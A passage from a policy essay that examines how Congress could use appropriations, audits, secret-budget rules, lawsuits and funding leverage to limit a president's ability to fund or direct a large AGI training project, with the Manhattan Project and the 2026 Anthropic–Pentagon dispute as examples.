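Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger stake. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), would make leading AI companies transfer half their shares to a public fund. The text published by his office also applies this tax to shares the companies issue later, including shares given to staff. The government would get voting rights and seats on company boards. A seven-member commission would oversee the fund, and the public would receive payments as its value grew. The Congressional Research Service warns in *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* that companies or shareholders could challenge the compulsory transfer in court.

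After *Slaughter*, Congress probably could not stop the president from dismissing the commissioners. A bill meant to share AI's profits with the public could therefore let the president control half the votes in every leading AI company. Congress could avoid this by giving the fund nonvoting shares.

The American Action Forum's *AI brought to you by the feds* points out that the government has acquired stakes or special voting rights in dozens of companies, but that stakes in AI companies would be its first in an industry's dominant firms. Adam Thierer makes a broader case against public ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls equity stakes "soft" nationalisation and argues that officials would start deciding which companies and products succeed. He prefers broad taxes or general regulation. Taxes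 would also better preserve Congress's control, because they would raise money without giving the president votes on company decisions.

Government ownership of AI companies could also make Congress less willing to restrain AI. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a reason to help that company grow. Members of Congress who had counted on the gains to pay for other programmes might be slow to vote for an audit that could delay the company's next model.

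### Chip exports, foreign investors and loans

In August 2025 the chip companies Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain sales to China in return for export licences. That December Trump approved sales of a more powerful Nvidia chip for a 25% share, which the administration later arranged to collect as an import tariff on chips that pass through the United States. The administration probably made this change because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law bars fees for licence applications.

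A 25% share of $24 billion in chip sales would bring in $6 billion, enough to rent half a gigawatt for a year. But this money also goes to the Treasury. An AGI project would gain more if the company delivered chips instead of cash. Congress should bar agencies from accepting cash or chips in return for a licence.

Foreign investment could provide much more. In a 2025 trade deal, Japan agreed to invest $550 billion in the United States, which would cover the high case for about 18 months. Trump chooses the projects after a committee led by the commerce secretary recommends them. Japan can refuse to fund a project, but the United States can then raise tariffs. The first projects, announced in February 2026, included a large gas-fired power plant in Ohio.

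The administration can argue that Japan is investing in American businesses like any other foreign investor, and that officials never receive the money. Under Price's theory this wouldn't matter much, because the president chooses how the money is used. The arrangement resembles the Enterprise in that respect, although it is public and Congress has not banned the projects. No court appears to have decided whether the miscellaneous receipts statute covers money like this, so Congress should settle the question by statute before the White House chooses an AGI data centre as one of the projects.

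The government can also help a company borrow. A July 2025 executive order directed the commerce secretary to start a financial support initiative for data centres, which could include loans, loan guarantees and agreements to buy what the centres produce. The AI Now Institute's *Reassert Congressional Authority over White House AI Executive Order Overreach* argues that Congress can require this support to go through the appropriations process and attach conditions to it.

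A loan guarantee lets a small appropriation support a very large project. Under a 1990 law, an agency generally needs an appropriation only for the amount it expects to lose. If officials expected to lose 2% on a $50 billion guarantee for a one-gigawatt site, they would need only $1 billion. OMB has the final say on these estimates, so a White House that favoured the project could approve an estimate that was too low. Congress should therefore limit the total that agencies can guarantee as well as the appropriation for expected losses.

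### Control without payment

During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' managers kept running the mills and the companies kept paying the workers, so the seizure needed almost no federal money. Congress could have done little to stop it by refusing funds. The Supreme Court ended the seizure in June 1952, less than two months after it began, because no law authorised it.

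A president would need a law that allowed him to seize an AI data centre. If he had one, the owner could sue for compensation, which would normally come from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation that pays court awards against the government. Congress would not vote on the payment. If a law forbade the seizure, the owner would probably have to ask a court to stop it, because courts generally award this compensation only for seizures that the law authorises.

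Under the Defense Production Act, the government normally has to pay for what it orders, but the president can also decide which customers get scarce goods first. He could try to move a favoured AI company's chip orders ahead of its rivals' while the company paid for the chips. He would have to show that this promoted national defence, though courts would probably accept a plausible explanation. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, so Congress could insist that any renewal exclude AGI training.

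It is less clear whether the Act allows the president to make a company change its model or drop restrictions on its use. The Pentagon threatened to use the Act this way against Anthropic in February 2026 but turned to procurement law instead.

Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. The company refused. In March, Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit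 Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion.

The department relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, granted the company a preliminary injunction, as O'Keefe notes. In August the California court ruled that the designation before it was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). But on 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

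The dispute supports the objection to relying on the power of the purse, because the Pentagon put heavy pressure on Anthropic, a leading AI company, without needing new money. Anthropic kept its restrictions anyway and raised $81 billion two months after losing in the appeals court, while the Pentagon lost access to its models. But a president needs only one willing company with a good enough model, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the February deadline.

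Congress could have intervened in this dispute by barring agencies from spending money on any contract that requires an AI company to remove specified safeguards. Agencies need an appropriation to buy AI, so such a limit would have a stronger constitutional basis than the 2011 ban on talks with China. But it wouldn't stop a company from removing the safeguards voluntarily to keep the president's favour.

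### What a funding ban would reach

The earlier model clause covers every "amount available to a federal agency", including money that did not come from an appropriation. The table shows how it applies to the ways a president might use private resources.

| What the president does | Would the model clause stop it? |
|---|---|
| Pays for a large training run with donated money | Yes, once an agency can spend the gift |
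| Has the Pentagon train a model on donated chips | Yes, because donated property is subject to the ban |
| Has a company train a model to the government's design for $1 | Probably, because officials would spend paid time on the design |
| Picks an AI data centre for a foreign investor to fund | Uncertain, if no agency receives the money |
| Votes the government's shares in favour of a training run | Probably not, because voting costs almost nothing |
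| Persuades a company to do the training itself | No, unless officials go on to support the run |

To cover the uncertain cases, Congress would have to regulate what officials do as well as what they spend:

> No federal officer or employee, including anyone in the Executive Office of the President, may direct or control a covered training run, whoever pays for it, unless a law specifically permits that run.

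This clause would need an exception for orders to delay, test or stop a run, or it would prevent safety regulators from doing their jobs. It would also need its own penalties, because the Antideficiency Act punishes unlawful spending and might not apply to an official who spent nothing. Even then, a company could build AGI and offer it to the president without being ordered to. Congress would need to regulate the company directly to stop that.

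Congress would keep more control over how much the government uses a finished model. A company might give agencies a small amount of computing power to win their goodwill, but giving them a gigawatt would cost it about $12 billion a year, and its shareholders would probably want the government to pay.

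## Following the money in a secret programme

If the government does pay for an AGI project, the payments may not appear in any public budget. Congress funds spy satellites, secret aircraft and most of the CIA's work through laws whose details few of its members ever read. A president could reasonably ask for the same secrecy for AGI, since a public budget would show China how large the project was and how fast it was growing.

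Congress still has to appropriate money for a secret programme, but few members know what the money is for. The president therefore has far fewer people to persuade.

### How Congress funds secret programmes

Each year's intelligence authorization law puts most of its amounts in a classified schedule. The public text of the fiscal 2026 version, part of Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), authorises money for "intelligence and intelligence-related activities". The schedule goes to the two appropriations committees and the president. Unlike an ordinary committee report, it is binding. The schedule for the fiscal 2027 bill "has the legal status of public law", according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Any senator may read it under the committee's rules.

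The public sees little more than two budget totals, one for the National Intelligence Program and one for the Military Intelligence Program. Together they came to $101.1 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. A 2007 law requires the director to publish the national total. No statute requires publication of the military total, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes, so the defense secretary could stop releasing it. When the Pentagon announced a military total of $30.9 billion for fiscal 2026, it said it would release no other figures or details, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026).

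Secret money is often held in other accounts. With OMB's approval, the CIA can receive money from any other agency for its authorised work, whatever the usual limits on transfers. Under the U.S. Code, it can then spend the money "without regard to limitations of appropriations from which transferred". If Congress attached an AGI ban to a single Pentagon research account, the ban might not apply to money transferred from that account to the CIA. The U.S. Code's *Limitation on transfer of funds between CIA and Department of Defense* requires notice to the appropriations committees, but not their approval, when such money will pay for an intelligence activity that hasn't previously been justified to Congress.

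The law also lets the CIA account for confidential, extraordinary or emergency spending with only a certificate signed by its director. The CIA's *Background of the Confidential Funds Authority of the Central Intelligence Agency* recounts that governments have used confidential funds since the American Revolution. At most other agencies, GAO can audit spending backed by such a certificate, but the U.S. Code's *Auditing expenditures approved without vouchers* exempts the CIA and leaves the review to the intelligence committees.

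Since 2022, the U.S. Code has required the CIA director to notify those committees and the defence appropriations subcommittees within 30 days after any "novel and significant" expenditure. In that time, the CIA could spend almost $500 million renting half a gigawatt of computing power.

The Pentagon runs its most secret projects as special access programmes, which restrict access to information more tightly than an ordinary top-secret classification does. Under the U.S. Code, the Pentagon must notify the armed services and appropriations committees and wait 30 days before starting one, but it doesn't need their approval. If the defense secretary decides that some details are too sensitive for the required reports, only the chair and senior minority member of each committee receive them. According to a note in the code, the requirement for annual reports on these programmes' costs ended in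 December 2021.

For a related category of secret programme, the secretary can start work without the usual wait if waiting would cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, and tell the committees up to 10 days later. But the same statute, *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures* in the U.S. Code, forbids the secretary and the director of national intelligence to limit the defence committees' access to any classified programme in their jurisdiction. A committee that suspected a secret AGI project could use this rule to demand the details.

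The president can restrict notice even further for covert actions, which are secret operations to influence events abroad. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* lets the president tell only eight people: the party leaders in each house and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. After 180 days the president must either inform the full committees or explain again why not. Training a model in Texas isn't a covert action in this sense, so this procedure shouldn't apply to it, though it might apply to a secret cyberattack that used the finished model. The Congressional Research Service (2019) also describes less formal briefings for just four intelligence committee leaders, who get no written record and may not take notes.

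A member who learns of a secret project can object privately, try to cut its line in the schedule, or vote against the whole bill without saying why. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained in a handwritten letter to Vice President Dick Cheney that he couldn't properly judge a secret surveillance programme because the secrecy rules kept him from consulting his staff or a lawyer. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, and the Senate can vote to publish a secret over the president's objection. But a senator who revealed a secret without such a vote could lose a committee seat or be expelled.

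Access to the schedule doesn't help much if its entries are vague. In 1994 leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee complained that they hadn't known the full cost, about $300 million, of a headquarters that the country's spy satellite agency was building near Washington. A government review found no intent to mislead. The agency had included the costs in its regular budget instead of presenting the building as a new project. A training run could go unnoticed in the same way if its cost were included in a line for "computing".

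### How Congress paid for the atomic bomb

Congress never voted openly on whether to build an atomic bomb. The government first funded atomic research in February 1940, with $6,000, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Over the next two years the work depended heavily on research money and emergency funds that Congress had left to President Roosevelt's discretion. On 28 December 1942 Roosevelt approved the construction of full-scale plants. A report from his science adviser, Vannevar Bush, had itemised $500 million of costs, but the project eventually cost more than $2 billion, according to Atomic Archive.

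The Army paid for most of the Manhattan Project from money for the Corps of Engineers and from a fund called "Expediting Production". Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, called getting the money while keeping the secret "a constant problem" (Patterson (1945), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*). In closed sessions, he told a House appropriations subcommittee that the Army's requests for these two funds were so large because of a secret project, which he described only in general terms.

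By early 1944 the Army needed too much money to rely on vague explanations. On 18 February Secretary of War Henry Stimson and two colleagues told the Speaker and the House's majority and minority leaders about the bomb. They briefed Senate leaders that June. Congress provided $800 million that year through an innocuous clause whose purpose only eight legislators knew, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson.

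Other members knew something was going on. The project employed 120,000 people, and constituents complained about waste and expensive housing. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating war spending, wanted his committee to inspect the plutonium works in Washington state, but the War Department refused. Stimson persuaded him to drop the inquiry, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Representative Albert Engel, an appropriator, demanded a visit in early 1944, and Patterson talked him out of it.

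In February 1945 Patterson asked another House subcommittee for permission to move more War Department money into the production fund. He disclosed that the project had spent $1.2 billion, but he declined to answer several other questions. The subcommittee raised no objection, but Engel threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which would have revealed nothing about the weapon. That May Engel and four other House members finally visited the plants in Tennessee.

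| Date | Money | What Congress knew | Control it had |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1940 | $6,000 | Almost nothing | None over this work in particular |
| December 1942 | $0.5bn itemised in Bush's report | No open vote on the plan | Only its general control of Army funding |
| February 1944 | $800m needed | House leaders knew the purpose | The leaders could have opposed the money |
| February 1945 | $1.2bn spent | A subcommittee knew the total but not the purpose | It could have opposed the transfer |
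| August 1945 | About $2bn spent | Everyone knew after Hiroshima | Too late to affect the first bombs |

Congress had some control because its leaders could have refused their consent. But they agreed with Roosevelt about the war, and nobody outside the small group could challenge their judgment. An AGI project would be more dangerous in this respect if the president's party led both houses.

### The Statement and Account Clause

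The sentence of the Constitution that contains the Appropriations Clause also requires the government to publish, "from time to time", "a regular Statement and Account" of "all" the public money it receives and spends. The word "all" seems to rule out secret budgets. Defenders of secrecy point to "from time to time", which the Constitutional Convention chose over a proposal for annual accounts. That phrase gives Congress freedom over timing, but it's a stretch to read it as permission never to publish.

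A 2018 accounting standard also lets agencies conceal classified activities by moving amounts from one agency's public financial statement to another's.

William Richardson, a taxpayer from Pennsylvania, sued because he thought the CIA's power to account for money by certificate violated the clause. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that he had no right to sue. Open Casebook's *Summary of United States v. Richardson, 418 U.S. 166 (1974)* describes his complaint as a "general grievance" that he shared with everyone else. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that perhaps nobody could sue, and said this suggested that the matter belonged to Congress and ultimately to the voters.

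The Court didn't decide whether secret accounts are constitutional. But a taxpayer who suspected secret spending on an AGI project still couldn't use the clause to force the government to reveal it.

Congress could give the public a stronger legal claim to spending information. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue for information that they said a statute required a political group to disclose, even though many other voters had the same complaint. A law requiring agencies to publish their yearly spending on large training runs might support a similar lawsuit.

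### Could an AGI project stay hidden?

The Manhattan Project cost less than 1% of the roughly $300 billion the United States spent on the Second World War. The low-case AGI project would take a similar share of the defence bill the Senate Appropriations Committee has proposed for 2027. The table compares the three cases with published budgets and shows the physical signs they would leave. The chip and electricity figures include a year's new data centres once they are running.

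| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | $7bn | $71bn | $364bn |
| Compared with the 2025 intelligence total | 7% | 70% | 360% |
| Compared with the proposed 2027 defence bill | 0.7% | 7% | 34% |
| Chips, at 2 kilowatts each | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million |
| Homes using as much electricity | 400,000 | 1.6 million | 6.5 million |
| Technical staff | 500 | 2,000 | 5,000 |

The high case is far too large to hide. The middle case would be very hard to hide, because it would displace most of the intelligence budget or a noticeable part of the Pentagon's. The government could probably hide the low case from the public and from most of Congress, as long as it rented the computing power.

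Half a gigawatt of rented computing would use as much electricity as a city, but the chips would already be running in a commercial data centre. If the cloud company moved them from ordinary customers to the government, the site's electricity use might not change. A new government site would be easier to spot because it would need power lines or gas turbines, cooling equipment and thousands of construction workers. Researchers already use satellite images to estimate the size of private AI sites. But a company could build the site under its own name, and satellite images can't show what the chips are computing.

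Suppliers' accounts might help a little. A listed company must disclose when one customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, although it doesn't have to name the customer. A $6 billion contract would be too small to require disclosure by the largest cloud companies. Securities law also lets an agency head, acting with the president's authority, excuse a company from some bookkeeping rules for national security work. The agency must send the intelligence committees a yearly summary of these orders, which could lead the committees to a secret contract.

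The project would also have to hire well-known researchers whose colleagues would notice if they left. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov realised that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and guessed that they were working on a bomb. A halt in publishing is a weaker clue for AI, because the leading companies already keep much of their research secret.

The people working on a secret programme may be the best source of information about it. The Manhattan Project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations, as Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists noted in 2014, and that was during a war most Americans supported. Intelligence employees can now legally take some concerns to the congressional committees. The Senate's fiscal 2027 intelligence bill would require inspectors general to explain within seven days how to do this securely, according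 to the Senate Intelligence Committee.

### Auditors, a named account and a ban on unlisted spending

Congress could give a small team of GAO auditors the security clearances to check any secret purchase of computing worth more than, say, $100 million, which would rent half a gigawatt of computing for about six days. To cover the CIA, Congress would have to repeal part of the agency's exemption from GAO audits. The auditors should be able to report to every member of the intelligence and defence committees, not just the leaders. The White House would object that every extra person increases the risk of a leak, but a dozen auditors would add little to the risk from the project's own staff of at least 500.

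The auditors would have to compare the bills with records of what the chips did. Electricity use is a useful check because, at the chip performance assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would take about 556,000 megawatt-hours. A site that had used only 300,000 couldn't have done the whole run. If a site had used 900,000 and the auditors could match only 300,000 to logged work, the other 600,000 would be enough for a run above the limit. The auditors would have to adjust the figure as chips improved. They would also have to add up the electricity from every site, because the project could otherwise hide a run by dividing it between sites.

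Congress should also give large training runs their own line in the classified schedule, even in years when the amount is zero. The line could have a code name, but the schedule would have to describe it plainly enough for a senator without technical staff to understand. The appropriators would need a matching line in their own classified documents. The Senate bill would require the intelligence agencies to report novel uses of AI before deploying them, but those reports might not cover the cost of training a model.

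A ban on unlisted spending would make the line binding. The U.S. Code already comes close for intelligence work. It lets agencies spend appropriated money only on activities that Congress has specifically authorised, and forbids them to fund anything for which Congress has denied money. However, an agency can move money to a "higher priority" intelligence activity after notifying the committees. Until 2010 the need had to be unforeseen, but now it's enough that the move "increases efficiency". The Pentagon could also call an AGI project weapons research and argue that the intelligence rules don't apply. A stricter ban might read:

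> No agency may obligate or expend any amount, from any source, for a covered training run unless the classified Schedule of Authorizations lists that run and a maximum amount for it. This section applies despite any power to transfer money or account for it by certificate, including under the Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949.

The last sentence matters because the 1949 act lets the CIA spend money "notwithstanding any other provisions of law", and the project's lawyers would cite those words. The ban would delay urgent legitimate work, as would the single account for AI training proposed earlier.

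Secret appropriations also create a problem for the model clause given earlier, which allows a training run once Congress passes a law that specifically funds it. A classified annex with the force of law might count as such a law, so a few leaders could put the approval in an annex that most members didn't read before passing the bill. To prevent this, Congress could require the public text to state that the law approves a covered training run, and still keep the amount and location secret. China would then learn that a run was planned, though it might already know from chip orders and satellite images.

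## Getting a funding limit enforced

Agency lawyers and budget officials stop most illegal spending before Congress or a court hears of it. Super recalls in *The Power of the Purse III* (2026) that for years "the lawyers won't allow it" could end an argument inside the executive branch. He argues that the current administration has cut agency lawyers out of the main spending decisions, and that employees who insist on following the law will probably lose their jobs. The Treasury Department's general counsel resigned rather than carry out a compensation plan that drew on the Judgment Fund, but Super says Trump has had little trouble finding other employees willing to spend money without a valid appropriation.

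If an agency's own lawyers didn't stop an illegal AGI project, GAO, the courts and Congress would have to stop it. They would have to act quickly, because a large training run may take only 100 days. The table shows how long some earlier attempts to enforce funding limits took.

| Attempt | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GAO's decision on withheld military aid to Ukraine | About 6 months | The administration had already released the aid |
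| GAO's decision on Agriculture Department offices in the 2018–19 shutdown | 17 months after the shutdown ended | The department reported the violation in 2025 |
| The House's lawsuit over health insurance subsidies | 18 months to a ruling | The House won, but the payments continued |
| The House's lawsuit over the border wall | 17 months to an appeals court ruling on whether it could sue | The Supreme Court later set the ruling aside |
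| A watchdog group's lawsuit over hidden apportionments | About 4 months from the day OMB took the site down | OMB restored the site |
| The House's subpoena to Don McGahn, a former White House counsel | About 2 years | He testified in private after Trump had left office |

### GAO

GAO can investigate an AGI project and publish a legal decision on it, but it can't order anyone to stop. In 2019 OMB's general counsel reminded agencies that when GAO reads a law differently, the executive branch "is not bound by its views". According to *The Crisis of Appropriations Law*, OMB told GAO in 2025 that it would cooperate only when this did not get in the way of the president's agenda, and OMB also tried to cut GAO's budget and limit GAO's power to sue.

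GAO's decisions can still help. Committees rely on them, and once GAO has found a practice illegal, officials find it harder to claim they broke the law by mistake. After the 2018–19 shutdown, GAO warned that it would treat repeat violations of the Antideficiency Act as "knowing and willful," which would make them crimes.

GAO can also work fast when the facts are public. It took four days to rule on the September 2026 pocket rescission, partly because it had settled the legal question in 2018. If a training run were secret, GAO would first have to find out what the money had bought. It can sue an agency for records, but not for records on activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

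The Impoundment Control Act lets the comptroller general, who heads GAO, ask a court to release money that the president is withholding. No similar law lets GAO ask a court to stop spending that Congress has forbidden. GAO could therefore sue to release the low-case project's $600 million in testing money if the president withheld it, but it couldn't sue to stop an illegal training run.

GAO has used this power once, in April 1975, when Comptroller General Elmer Staats sued the Ford administration over about $264 million that Congress had provided to help lower-income families buy homes. The administration's lawyers argued that an officer of Congress could not bring such a case. The court in *Staats v. Lynn* did not rule on this argument because the administration released the money later that year.

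The administration's objection looks stronger now than it did then. In 1976 the Supreme Court said that suing to enforce federal law is generally a job for the executive branch, and in *Bowsher* (1986) it added that an official whom Congress can remove may not do executive work. This may be one reason GAO brought no lawsuit in 2025 despite repeatedly finding illegal impoundments. If it sued and lost on constitutional grounds, it could no longer threaten to sue. If courts also held that nobody else may enforce the Act, the Act would become unenforceable.

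### Who runs GAO

Comptroller General Gene Dodaro's 15-year term ended in December 2025, and GAO's chief operating officer, Orice Williams Brown, became acting head. On 16 November 2026 Trump nominated Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, to the permanent post. Krawzak (2026), in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*, called it unprecedented for a president to nominate a top OMB official to lead GAO, given how often the two offices have clashed.

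By law, a bipartisan congressional commission recommends at least three candidates to lead the GAO (Krawzak, *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down*, 2026). The previous search took more than a year. This time members had 24 hours to find candidates (Heckman, *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader*, 2026). The hurry probably has to do with Democrats winning both houses of Congress on 3 November. They take over in January, and if the Senate confirms Ueland before then, he could serve until 2041. Congress could remove him only by impeachment or by a joint resolution, which the president could veto.

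Ueland knows Congress well, having run the Republican staff of the Senate Budget Committee for four years. He promised senators that he would oversee the administration he had worked for, according to Heckman and Newhouse's *‘I’m not here as a plant’* (2026). His critics point to his record. Lindgrensavage (2026), in *A Senate committee just advanced Russ Vought’s deputy to be budget watchdog*, notes that he publicly celebrated the Supreme Court's 2025 order on the pocket rescission. (Lindgrensavage writes for Protect Democracy, an advocacy group that opposes the administration on impoundment.)

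A Senate committee approved Ueland on 1 December by 8 votes to 7, along party lines (Litman, 2026). John Curtis, a Republican who had worried that the choice was too partisan, accepted Ueland's promise to protect GAO's independence (Talking Points Memo, *Curtis Is Convinced Vought’s Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO’s ‘Independence’*, 2026). But Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, refused to let the Senate confirm Ueland in a group with other nominees (Heckman, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*, 2026). Republican leaders then left Ueland out of the group they hope to confirm in December (Anderson, *GAO Watchdog*, 2026). The Senate could still vote on him separately before January.

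The nomination affects how Congress should write an AGI limit. The model clause given earlier requires a report from the comptroller general and then a new law before a large training run can start. If a comptroller general friendly to the president wrote a reassuring report, Congress could still refuse to pass the law. A milder clause that released the money as soon as GAO reported would not give Congress that chance.

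### Why nobody may be able to sue

A federal court can order officials to stop spending, but only if someone with standing brings the case. Standing requires a concrete injury that the spending caused and that a court order would fix.

Suppose the Pentagon spends $1.6 billion on a training run that Congress has banned. The cloud company is being paid, so it has no reason to sue. Taxpayers lose money, but the Supreme Court held in *Richardson* that a grievance they share with everyone else isn't enough to let them sue. A rival company might be able to challenge the contract award, but it would want the contract for itself, so the project would continue under a different supplier.

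People who lose out when the Pentagon moves money have a better argument, though it often fails too. The first Trump administration took $20 million from a project at Fort Bliss, an army base in Texas, to pay for the border wall. The surrounding county sued over the economic damage, and in 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that the county lacked standing.

People living near a new data centre could show an injury if its gas turbines polluted their air. They would also need a law that lets them enforce the spending limit, and the Supreme Court doubted in 2019 that the environmental groups suing over the border wall had one. They could sue under pollution law instead, but that might only force the project to fit cleaner turbines. If the project rented chips in an existing data centre, the neighbours might notice no change.

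People can show an injury more easily once the government uses the finished model on them. In 2014 Congress barred the Justice Department from using its funds to interfere with state medical marijuana laws. Two years later, in *United States v. McIntosh*, a federal appeals court let defendants use this rider to challenge their own prosecutions. If Congress banned the use of an AGI in criminal cases, a defendant could probably do the same. No defendant could enforce a ban on training this way, which is a practical argument for limiting both training and use.

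Even a plaintiff with standing might lose on the wording, because the word "hereafter" doesn't always make a rider last beyond its first year. One housing rider from the late 1990s provided that no funds "in this Act or any other Act may hereafter" go to certain projects. A federal appeals court read it as lasting one year, partly because another section of the law had clearer wording. The model clause also relies on "hereafter", so "fiscal year 2027 and each fiscal year thereafter" would be safer.

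### Lawsuits by the House

The House of Representatives may have the best claim to standing to sue, because spending without an appropriation takes away its right to refuse the money. In 2014 the Republican House sued the Obama administration over health insurance subsidies that it said Congress had never funded. A district judge let the case go ahead and ruled for the House in 2016, but she allowed the payments to continue during the appeal. The Trump administration later ended the payments and the two sides settled, so no higher court decided the case.

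In 2019 the Democratic House sued the administration over spending on the border wall. The district judge dismissed the case because the House had political tools it could use instead. The D.C. Circuit revived part of it the next year, because the Constitution lets either house block an appropriation alone and the administration had allegedly spent money without the House's consent. The Supreme Court later set that decision aside, which left open whether one house can sue over such spending.

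A group of members probably can't bring such a case on their own. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled that six members who had voted against a law could not sue to challenge it. The House therefore needs a majority willing to sue, and both of these lawsuits came from a House whose majority opposed the president. The election makes a lawsuit over illegal AGI spending much more likely from January 2027 than in 2026. The administration could slow such a lawsuit by claiming that the evidence was a state secret.

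### What the 2025 grant orders did

An organisation that loses funding for AI safety work has an obvious injury, but two Supreme Court orders, analysed in The Regulatory Review, make it hard to find a court that can help in time.

In *Department of Education v. California*, eight states sued over the cancelled teacher-training grants. The Supreme Court sided with the government 5–4 because the majority treated the grants as contracts, and contract claims for money against the government belong in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money afterwards, but it generally can't order an agency to restart a grant.

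In *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, researchers challenged the cancellation of their grants and the agency's written policy on what research it would no longer fund. Four justices would have let both challenges proceed in an ordinary federal court, and four would have sided with the government on both. Justice Amy Coney Barrett cast the deciding vote on each, sending the grant challenge to the Court of Federal Claims but leaving the policy challenge in the ordinary court.

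Suppose the Energy Department cancelled a university's $5 million grant to study how to control advanced AI. The university might win its money back years later, after the researchers had found other jobs. If the department had a written policy against funding critics of its AGI project, the university could immediately ask an ordinary court to strike down the policy. Officials who understood Barrett's opinion might therefore avoid putting such a policy in writing.

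The orders would matter much less in a case about illegal spending. Someone who asks a court to stop a training run isn't claiming money under a contract, so the case could stay in an ordinary court.

### Refusing the next bill

Congress can refuse the president's next funding request without having standing to sue. It can also provide money for shorter periods. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* suggests funding the government for only a couple of months at a time if the president breaks spending deals, so that he has to return to Congress sooner. This would make planning very hard for every agency, but Congress could put only an AGI project's computing money on a two-month schedule. It would then have a chance to stop a 100-day training run partway through.

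The 2025 shutdown is a discouraging example of what happens when negotiations fail. Senate Democrats refused to support a stopgap funding bill, and much of the government closed on 1 October for 43 days, the longest shutdown on record. The Democrats wanted to extend health insurance subsidies and hardly mentioned the power of the purse. Eight members of their caucus eventually voted to reopen the government in return for a Senate vote on the subsidies, and the extension failed in December. The deal reversed the administration's layoffs during the shutdown but added no protection for Congress's control of spending.

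The White House also had considerable influence over who suffered. It paid the troops from research accounts and law enforcement officers from reconciliation money, while programmes it valued less shut down. A president who valued an AGI project would probably protect it the same way, so the project's opponents might give in first.

Party loyalty explains part of Congress's weakness. Almost all Republicans voted for the July 2025 rescissions, including appropriators who had helped negotiate the original spending. But Senate Democrats had the votes to block funding bills in March 2025 and again that autumn, and both times they settled without new limits on the president. They wanted to win back Congress and thought voters cared more about health care. In early 2026 Congress passed more detailed spending laws, but an administration spokesperson said these did not weaken the administration's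 authority to control spending.

Pressure from members sometimes works quickly. In summer 2025 the administration held back more than $5 billion for schools and released it within about a month, after lawsuits and complaints from both parties. Almost every member represents schools that were waiting for that money. Members would probably press less hard if an AGI project skipped its safety tests, because very few of them represent anyone who would notice.

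From January, Democrats will have at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Take Congress With Oversight Power and a 60-Vote Hurdle* (2026). They could put an AGI limit in a spending bill themselves, and if they persuaded up to six Republican senators to give it the 60 votes it needs, Trump would have to sign it or veto the government's funding. In 2025 he could blame the shutdown on a Senate minority, but that would be harder if he had vetoed a bill that both houses passed. Democrats can't block government funding over every issue, though, and those in the House plan to start with health care and the Iran war, according to ABC News' *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026).

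### Offices, nominees and subpoenas

Congress can cut the budget of the office responsible, as it did to the White House science office after it held talks with China in 2011. Cutting OMB's budget could backfire, because an understaffed OMB could be slow to apportion money for the programmes Congress wants to protect. The House can also use a procedure called the Holman Rule to cut one official's salary to $1. However, an official who believed in the project might well work for $1, and a court might see the cut as an unconstitutional punishment under *Lovett*.

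Congress is on safer legal ground when it withholds something an official wants until a condition is met. The fiscal 2026 defense authorization law withholds a quarter of the defense secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon delivers several overdue reports and unedited video of military strikes. Congress could do the same to get records of an AGI project's computer use.

The Senate can refuse to confirm the president's nominees until he obeys a spending law. Democrats already plan to challenge Trump's nominees, according to Reed and Freeman's *Democratic leaders outline agenda after sweeping Congress in midterms* (2026). Blocking nominees gives the Senate no leverage over officials it has already confirmed, such as Vought, and the president can fill many vacancies with acting officials for months.

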